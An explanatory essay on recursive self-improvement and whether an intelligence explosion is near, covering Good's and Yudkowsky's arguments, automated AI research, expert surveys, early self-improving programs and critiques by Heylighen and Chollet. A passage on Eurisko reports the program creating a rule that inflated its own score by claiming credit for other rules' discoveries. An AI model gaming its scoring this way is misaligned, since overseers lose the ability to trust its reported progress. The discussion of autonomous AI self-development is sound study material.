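# Is recursive self-improvement remote? The case that superintelligence would emerge gradually, and the case against

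## What recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. If the process ran fast enough it could cause an intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less. Most writers on the subject have superintelligence in mind as the end point: an intellect, single or collective, that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. For decades this was a theoretical topic. It is now partly a practical one, since AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

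People disagree about whether RSI is possible, how fast it would go, and whether superintelligence would come out of a laboratory or develop slowly along with the rest of society. Some of the disagreement is about words, because two people can both call RSI "remote" and mean different things.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the classic version of the argument in 1965. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists earlier work by both men. In a 1951 text, Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and in a 1959 paper, Good described a machine that designs a better machine.

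Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Several later quotations omit that condition, but the writer Vernor Vinge reprinted the full sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine within the twentieth century.

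An intelligence explosion requires a series of improvements. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's text implies such a series, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, each more able than the last at AI research and other tasks. But Good's premises do not specify how large each improvement is. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, capability doubles about every seven generations and keeps growing. If the gains are 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, capability levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Both series satisfy the premise that each machine can design a better one. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010 and named it the proportionality thesis. It holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity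 to design intelligent systems. Much of the modern dispute is about whether this thesis is true.

Good also assumed a more capable machine than his argument requires, because only the ability to design AI matters for the loop. A machine that was better than people at AI research could start the same process even if it was poor at law and poetry. The current debate is therefore mostly about automating AI research, that is, using AI systems to do the work of the people who develop AI. Chan and colleagues think this work may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success.

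### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "recursive self-improvement" in a narrower sense. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) and a follow-up a day later, he used it to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures it thinks with.

In the example, someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. The task resembles any other programming job, such as writing a chess program, but if the AI uses X for its own memories, it can install the new algorithm in itself and take on the next problem with a better memory. Writing a chess program, however good, gives it no such advantage. Yudkowsky applied the same distinction to human history. Farming supported more inventors and science gave them better methods, but neither changed the design of the human brain.

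Yudkowsky compared the difference to two ways of holding a bond that pays $10 of interest a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $300 over thirty years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. If the original bond cost $100, the first owner's total is $400, counting the bond, and the second's is about $1,745.

Self-modification alone does not guarantee growth of this kind, and Yudkowsky gave two examples in which improvement stops. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, can compile itself, but it speeds up only once, by perhaps 50 percent. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to them and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky expected a real self-improving AI either to stall as these programs did or to take off within weeks or hours, and thought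 a moderate pace in between very unlikely.

Today, a company typically trains a new AI model with help from the old one, then retires the old one. This does not fit the picture of a mind editing its own source code very well, but Ord and most recent writers count it as RSI too.

### The range of the term

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) compares some sixty years of definitions, which do not agree. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", to cover everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has distinguished a "maximalist" version, which matches that definition, from a "prosaic" one, in which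 AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

The job of speeding up the code that trains an AI model illustrates the range. Faster code lets a laboratory train the same model sooner, or a larger one for the same money.

**A model revising its own answer.** Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the starting speed on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The answer improves with each attempt but the model itself does not change, so this is self-improvement only in a loose sense. It becomes part of a real loop when developers train the next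 model on the current one's output. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that this already happens.

**AI tools that help human researchers.** Now an engineer uses the same skill on the code that will train the company's next large model. The engineer finds the slow part, asks the AI for a faster version, checks it and puts it to use. The next model arrives sooner and is better at helping to build the one after that. This is Clark's prosaic RSI. The loop needs a person in every cycle, so it can go no faster than people can review what the AI writes.

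When **AI runs whole research projects**, a person sets only a goal, such as cheaper training, and a group of AI agents proposes ideas, designs and runs experiments, and compares the results. Anthropic published an example in April 2026, though its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

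In a closed loop, an AI system develops its successor without any human decisions. It might decide, for example, to work on training speed before better data or a new design. It then finds an improvement and uses it to train its successor, which takes over. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

Two people may therefore agree on every fact about what AI systems do today and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. The four cases differ in how many of the decisions people still make.

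### Software and hardware

AI can improve AI through hardware, meaning more or better chips, or through software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods on the chips a company already has. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has historically grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3, though some estimates for recent models are nearer 6. Increased spending on hardware has added a further factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying 1.5, 3 and 2.5 gives a roughly tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

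The software loop could run faster because its results don't have to be manufactured. If a model finds a quicker way to run the training code, engineers can use it the same afternoon, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured and installed in a data centre, a cycle that takes years. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for this reason.

The time each pass through the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, matters as much as the gain per pass. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that came from slower decays, so the neutron count doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi could watch it and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. If each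 neutron had still led to 1.0006 new ones but the reaction had not depended on these late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Software loops have delays too. A large training run can take three months or more, though developers can shorten the wait by improving a model they have already trained. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a software loop still depends partly on hardware.

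### Three claims that sound alike

"RSI is remote" can stand for at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

*Nobody works on it* is a claim about how researchers spend their time and money, and it becomes false when a company starts a project. By itself, it doesn't show whether the project would succeed. Neglect is some evidence of difficulty if experts studied the idea closely and gave it up, but very little if they never studied it.

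Some critics argue that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not work. A few say machines cannot produce minds at all, citing, for instance, Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. More commonly, critics argue that the gains would die out, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle" in the 2013 paper. In a fizzle, each further gain takes so much more effort than the last that a million copies of a genius achieve little more than one. This could happen even if companies spent heavily on RSI.

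*It would work slowly.* On this view, self-improvement does keep producing further gains, but AI joins a world economy already full of intelligent people making discoveries, so growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky calls this "intelligence combustion" and loosely attributes the view to the economist Robin Hanson. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research counts against a complete fizzle, but it doesn't distinguish combustion from explosion, because both begin with a speed-up.

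### Gradual and explosive, in years

Yudkowsky's estimate of weeks or hours is at the fast extreme, and recent estimates are slower. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which AI does all AI research and the returns to research stay at the levels that historical data suggest. If nothing else slows progress, its pace rises tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's rate then takes about five weeks. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, gave a more cautious estimate in March 2025 that one year would most likely bring three years' worth of AI progress, and possibly as much as ten years' worth, as 80,000 Hours reports in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

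A takeoff described as "gradual" could still be fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That four-year doubling requires growth of around 19 percent a year. In 2008, Hanson estimated that the economy was doubling about every 15 years, which is growth of under 5 percent a year. Many sceptics have in mind a much slower process, in which AI improves at an ordinary pace over decades and institutions adjust. Christiano also measures takeoff by economic output, while Chan and colleagues measure progress in AI, which could be rapid inside a few companies for some time before the effect appeared in output.

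Gradual progress can still lead to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who define it as a system more capable than large organisations of people, describe four routes to it from human-level AI: recursive improvement, further scaling of existing methods, new kinds of AI, and large collectives of AI agents working together. Several could happen at once, and the last three don't need an intelligence explosion. If effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, it would increase by a factor of ten billion without the growth rate ever rising. It is uncertain how much more capable this would make AI. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, even this growth would yield only steady progress, and the date of superintelligence would depend on how far above human level the threshold is.

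## Why many AI researchers thought recursive self-improvement remote

For decades most AI researchers paid little attention to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and those who discussed it in public were often doubtful. Researchers were more dismissive of the idea in their best-known joint statement, from 2009, than in surveys since then.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about where AI was heading. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian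 conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

The chairs published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It described an intelligence explosion as the possibility that computers will one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. It recorded "overall skepticism" about this, about a "coming singularity" and about any large-scale loss of control. The group wanted AI scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to explain why they themselves felt comfortable.

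The report contains no probabilities and very little argument. The closest thing to a reason is a contrast with the biologists of 1975, who met during a moratorium, soon after they learned to modify genes. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its variants, so that people could judge how likely each one was. That is hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public, because the panel was calling an event improbable when some of its members thought it still needed a proper definition.

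Later sceptics cite the panel as an authority. The philosopher David Thorstad opens *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) with it, then makes a separate argument about growth rates.

### Surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes two early polls on when machines would match human intelligence. In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of these, 1 percent expected adult human-level intelligence in ten years, 17 percent in twenty, and 25 percent in more than fifty. In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked 123 people for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". People who held either view had little reason to wonder how fast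 AI would improve after it matched humans.

Müller and Bostrom put that question to researchers directly. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied:

- 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 of 111 participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's
- 26 of about 250 members of a Greek association of AI researchers
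- 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI

"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of existing by 2040. The survey also asked respondents to assume that such AI exists and estimate how likely it was that AI greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. The estimates were lower among the most-cited authors, at 5 and 50 percent, and higher among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, at 15 and 90 percent.

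The sample has obvious weaknesses. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, and that the largest group came from a specialism committed to building general AI. Refusals may also have biased the sample. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, declined to answer what he called a biased questionnaire and said that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply. Only three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, though three answers are too few to rule it out.

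Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, polled 193 Fellows of AAAI, a group of senior researchers, on when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. This is probably the clearest evidence that the field's senior people thought superintelligence remote. But "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, so the poll can't separate people who expected superintelligence in a generation from people who thought it hardly worth discussing.

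The Berkeley research group AI Impacts has the longest series, with similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the three rounds. AI Impacts defined human-level AI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how soon after that point there would be AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", and AI that was only vastly cheaper also counted. The table gives the median probabilities.

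| Survey | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups, 2012–13 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 214 | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 282 | 10% | 60% |

AI Impacts also asked a separate group of respondents about the argument for an explosion. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster. In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29 percent of 299 respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about even odds, and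 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The answers had barely changed since the 2016 survey, when the corresponding figures were 29, 21 and 50 percent, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Researchers leaned against an intelligence explosion, but they were far from unanimous, and more than half gave the argument for one at least a 40 percent chance of being right. "Remote" can mean that the change would be slow or that it would start late. These questions had respondents assume that AI had already reached human level or taken over research, so their doubts here were about speed. Researchers' doubts about timing appear in the combined 2022 forecast, which did not reach even odds of human-level AI until 2060. A typical researcher expected a late start and then a transition that would take decades.

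The forecast date was much less stable than the opinion about speed. It moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then to 2047 in the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The wording of the question also had a large effect. People asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put them 34 years away.

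No survey since 2023 has repeated the AI Impacts questions on a comparable sample, and newer surveys have asked about different things. AAAI reported in March 2025 that 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, a finding that the think tank Brookings cites. This result concerns current methods rather than self-improvement, which might itself find the missing method. In another survey, which Sandle (2026) covers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can favour that without expecting an intelligence explosion, though the 2009 panel seems unlikely to have agreed to it. Opinion does seem to have changed. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the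 “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), itself a sceptical essay, describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers, though this is one observer's impression.

### The reasons behind the view

Most of the reasons concerned the state of AI at the time rather than Good's logic. Müller and Bostrom write that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most researchers, who worked on specific scientific and engineering problems, while a small minority pursued general AI directly. Success at such problems did not bring self-improvement any closer, since a speech recogniser could improve every year for a decade and still be unable to write any of its own code.

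Researchers also disagreed about how general AI might come about, and it's hard to plan a machine that redesigns itself without knowing what the first design should be. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick as many promising approaches as they liked. Cognitive science came top with 48 percent, ahead of artificial neural networks, the basis of today's systems, with 40 percent. About a third ticked methods that were "currently completely unknown", and 18 percent thought that no method would ever contribute.

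A few people had tried to build self-improving programs, with discouraging results. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote a program called AM, which explored elementary mathematics using about 240 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped making useful discoveries, because Lenat's rules for reasoning about sets were of little use for numbers. He designed his next program, Eurisko, to fix this. It stored its rules in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so it could alter both in the same way. It gave more running time to rules with higher scores for usefulness.

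Eurisko's one famous success was designing fleets for a space-war game, which Lenat used to win the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. He discarded bad results as the program ran, and put his own share of the credit at about 60 percent. But Eurisko also produced a rule that raised its own score by adding its name to the list of discoverers of other rules' finds. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why progress had slowed. AM had worked because short pieces of code in Lisp, its programming language, correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small random change to one idea often produced another that made sense. Rules of thumb took much more code, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense. The early gains had come from a good match between language and subject, which Lenat had supplied and the program could not renew. In 1984 he began writing down common-sense knowledge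 by hand instead.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, proposed a design for a self-improving program, which he called the Gödel machine. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what it knows about its surroundings. While one part of the program acts in the world, another searches systematically for a proof that rewriting some of the code now would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the program makes the change. The rewrite can replace any part, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber showed that every such change is the best available, given the axioms, because the program must first prove that making it is better than waiting for an alternative.

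A Gödel machine changes its own program only after proving that the change will be useful. Finding such a proof for a large program with an incomplete model of the world could take longer than anyone can wait, and Gödel's theorem implies that some useful changes cannot be proved useful. The machine remained a theoretical design, which showed that a self-improving program is a coherent idea but gave sceptics no reason to expect one soon.

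Eurisko made changes easily but tested them poorly, while the Gödel machine had a perfect test that hardly any change could pass in practice. Human AI researchers work between these extremes, guessing at a promising change, running an experiment, and revising the guess. No program could do this, and I think that was the sceptics' strongest reason for doubt, because recursive self-improvement requires this particular skill. In 2023, researchers still expected a long wait for it. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and of being able to do the research and write such a paper itself within 19.

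### From "nobody works on it" to "it is remote"

People sometimes made the shorter argument that RSI must be far away because almost nobody was working on it. If RSI can only come from a dedicated programme, such a programme needs at least ten years, and nobody has started one, then RSI is at least ten years away. But this conclusion doesn't follow if either of the first two conditions is false.

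Even a huge dedicated programme can finish within a few years. The Manhattan Project began in earnest in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Someone who saw no bomb factories in 1941 could have ruled out a bomb for only the next three or four years.

The lack of work on RSI might still be some evidence that it is remote, if experts would be likely to start work once it came within reach. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would be to start. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that RSI is near, and a 90 percent chance that nobody would be working on it if it were remote. If the chance that nobody would be working on it were only 30 percent with RSI near, learning that nobody is would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If that chance were 80 percent, because researchers would probably ignore the subject even then, the estimate would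 fall only to about 18 percent.

**RSI could be a by-product.** Companies have good commercial reasons to build AI that writes software, and AI systems are software, so a laboratory could acquire most of what it needs for RSI while developing a coding assistant to sell. Researchers interviewed in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected coding skill to gradually become the ability to develop AI.

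The best reply is that research takes more than coding. Somebody has to choose the problem, design the experiment and decide whether to believe the result. The researchers of 2023 made this distinction, expecting AI to build a payment website from scratch by 2028 but not to produce a good machine-learning paper until about 2042. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that no AI architecture has shown sustained, open-ended improvement of itself without people. That is a good reason to doubt that a closed loop will appear by accident, but a much weaker reason to doubt a loop that includes people, which a company could set up simply by giving its own engineers the product it sells. Once the skills exist, the dedicated work that remains might take only months, so the argument from inactivity does little to establish the date.

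**Experts have previously misjudged how close a breakthrough was.** In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the neutron chain reaction. Nine years after the speech, Enrico Fermi's reactor sustained one. Fermi had also been doubtful. In 1939 he called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent. Ten percent is also the median chance that AI researchers gave to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI.

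Sceptics can reply that Rutherford is a hand-picked example, and that AI has a long record of the opposite mistake, predicting advances too early. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Müller and Bostrom note that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. On this reading, expert error should make us more uncertain in both directions, rather than lead us to expect RSI soon.

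That seems right about the dates, but Rutherford's mistake is also instructive because he treated the limits of one method as the limits of the field. He was correct about the method he knew, firing particles at atoms one by one, which lost a lot of energy. The doubters of 2009 were in a similar position. They judged their existing programs accurately but had no way to know what large neural networks would do.

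Some recent forecasts have also been far too cautious. In 2023 researchers gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that three years later an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. A person took part, and a mathematical proof, unlike a result in AI research, can be checked without an experiment. The error is still a reason to doubt the 19-year forecast in the same survey.

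**Researchers may have neglected recursive self-improvement because it didn't interest them.** A researcher in 2005 could publish a better speech recogniser within a year, whereas a failed attempt at a self-improving program might produce nothing publishable and damage the researcher's career. The AAAI panel complained that outsiders focused on radical outcomes at the expense of nearer ones, which suggests that the subject was not very respectable. If researchers avoided recursive self-improvement for reasons like these, their avoidance is almost no evidence of how hard it is.

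But Good's argument had been in print since 1965, and the reward for success would have been enormous. Promising ideas usually attract interest, so if a plausible approach had existed, some ambitious person would probably have tried it. Lenat did try one, but it achieved little.

This is the most persuasive of the replies, but it relies on only a few attempts. They were small projects on the computers of their day, and they failed because their programs could not judge their own ideas as a researcher does. The sceptics' case therefore depended on that missing ability, and the lack of researchers working on RSI added little to it. Anyone can test AI systems for the ability directly, whether or not their developers say they are working on RSI.

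## The argument that intelligence depends on body, surroundings and culture

Some critics would doubt an intelligence explosion even if AI systems had every skill of a good researcher. They hold that intelligence belongs to a mind together with its body, surroundings and culture, not to a brain or program alone. On this view, called situated intelligence, an AI could not get far by rewriting its own program, because the other things that make it capable would stay the same.

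The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued this in 2012, the AI researcher François Chollet in 2017 and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in 2021. All three expected progress to continue, but to come from civilisation as a whole rather than from one machine working on itself.

### A mind cut off from the world

Heylighen wrote *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) against Chalmers, the philosopher whose proportionality thesis fills the gap in Good's argument. The title refers to a thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a tank and feed it artificial signals. Heylighen thought that Chalmers's self-amplifying AI was a similarly closed system, which grows more intelligent by working on itself. He denied that intelligence could arise this way, because he thought it developed through a constant, high-bandwidth exchange with the outside world through the senses and movement.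 An animal acts, perceives the result and adjusts its next action, but a closed system has no such results to learn from. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "global brain".

Cosmelli and Thompson (2012) took the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment literally and asked what a vat would have to do to sustain a brain. They concluded that it would be some kind of autonomous agent with a body, and so "no vat at all". By a body they mean a self-regulating system that has internal processes of its own and can sense and act on the outside world. They were writing about consciousness, so their conclusion doesn't settle what intelligence needs. But their definition of a body doesn't include flesh, and an AI system that runs code, reads the web and controls laboratory equipment meets at least the part about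 sensing and acting.

Heylighen's argument is therefore strong against a sealed computer but much weaker against the systems that companies build. When Claude revises training code in Anthropic's speed test, it learns from each timed run, which is an exchange with an environment. That environment is a computer, the part of the world that matters most for improving software. To cure a disease, a system would need access to cells and patients. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that a mind can become good only at things it can try or learn about from others who have tried them.

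### Whether all intelligence is specialised

Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras and was then working at Google, made this case in the most detail. He first called his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

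In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but he objected to treating intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, the way height is a property of a building.

Chollet's first premise is that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialized for living as an octopus, and a human's for living as a human. People learn language easily because they are born ready to learn it, but they have little working memory and are bad at planning decades ahead. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

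An example with coin flips shows why the theorem is true. Three flips can come out in eight ways. Suppose all eight are equally likely, and a program is given two heads and must guess the third flip. Two of the eight sequences begin with two heads. One ends in heads and the other in tails, so the program has an even chance of being right whatever it guesses. The same holds after any other beginning and for sequences of any length, so all methods of guessing are equally accurate when averaged over every possible sequence.

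Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because it gives equal weight to every possible sequence. If every sequence were equally likely, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times would be as likely as ever to land tails next, and nobody could learn from experience. But our universe has regularities. An electron will have the same charge tomorrow as today, and a coin with that record is almost certainly biased. A method that exploits these regularities can work well in our universe even though it would do badly in some imaginary ones.

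Some methods also exploit many more regularities than others. A program that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most other coins. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the eighteenth century, starts with no opinion about the bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip this chance of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

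Before any flips, the rule gives heads a chance of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. Within a couple of hundred flips, the rule does about as well as the 73 percent program on that program's own coin, and it does equally well on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. It loses very little when there is nothing to learn. If a fair coin gives 510 heads in 1,000 flips, the rule estimates a 51 percent chance of another head.

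But Laplace's rule misses patterns in the order of the flips. If a sequence keeps repeating head, tail, tail, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip correctly. Yudkowsky placed Solomonoff induction above the person. It is a mathematical ideal that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. No real computer could carry it out, but it is more general than a person in the same sense that a person is more general than Laplace's rule.

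Chollet also asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. It might not survive more than a few days, since it comes prepared for hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, and that they drive cars and fly aeroplanes although their ancestors did neither. A person who had to control octopus arms could write machine-learning software to do it. If an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. Some experience is always necessary, but that doesn't mean an AI would need enough to slow it down.

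In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea of intelligence without relying on the mathematics. He compared it to strength, which is shorthand for many separate abilities, such as lifting weights and winning wrestling matches, that tend to go together. Mental abilities also go together, and scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands. Alexander noted that AI models show the same pattern, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT. The word "intelligence" becomes useless only for close comparisons, such as whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven.

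The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a more careful version of Chollet's premise. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and accept that it comes in degrees. But goals and environments are countless, and any way of combining performance across them into one score is arbitrary. AI may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Even where it excels, it may make errors that few people would make. They point out that if intelligence has no single scale, intelligence itself can't grow exponentially.

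This is a fair objection to a graph with "intelligence" on the vertical axis, but a weaker one to RSI, which needs only skill at AI research. An unusual mix of abilities would still matter if research depended on something the system did badly, such as choosing which questions to study, because that weakness could hold back the rest of the work. Chollet was right that every mind is specialised to some degree, but this doesn't limit how good a mind can become at any particular skill. He also said that intelligent systems have some degree of generality.

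### Whether brains or surroundings hold people back

Chollet's second premise is that surroundings, rather than brains, usually limit what people achieve. Someone with great natural ability who lived 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Children who grow up without human company may never acquire language. Today many people with exceptional IQs lead ordinary lives. In the interview, Chollet described Einstein's achievements as the meeting of a genius with a big problem at the right time, without which Einstein might have remained a patent clerk.

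The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of this. He observed that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But Barak added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. An AI company would be closer to having such a population than a lone genius.

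Yudkowsky objected mainly that people are too alike for the comparison to show much. No genius has had a brain a hundred times the normal size or one that ran ten thousand times faster. Nor could a genius have a complex new mental faculty that other people lack. If a faculty needed ten genes, each present in half the population, all ten would occur together in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for natural selection to build up the faculty. The differences between people are variations on one design, so they are a poor guide to what a different design could do.

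He made the same point with chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than the average one, so a chimpanzee who reasoned as Chollet did might conclude that brains make little difference. Yet humans, whose brains are larger and differently organised, have been to the Moon. Anyone who argues that greater intelligence would bring little extra power has to explain why the step from chimpanzees to humans brought so much.

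Chollet could reply that most of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from culture, since he wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". But culture can't be the whole explanation, because psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes and none acquired language as a child does. Human culture is useful only to a brain that can absorb it, so a better brain might get more out of the same surroundings.

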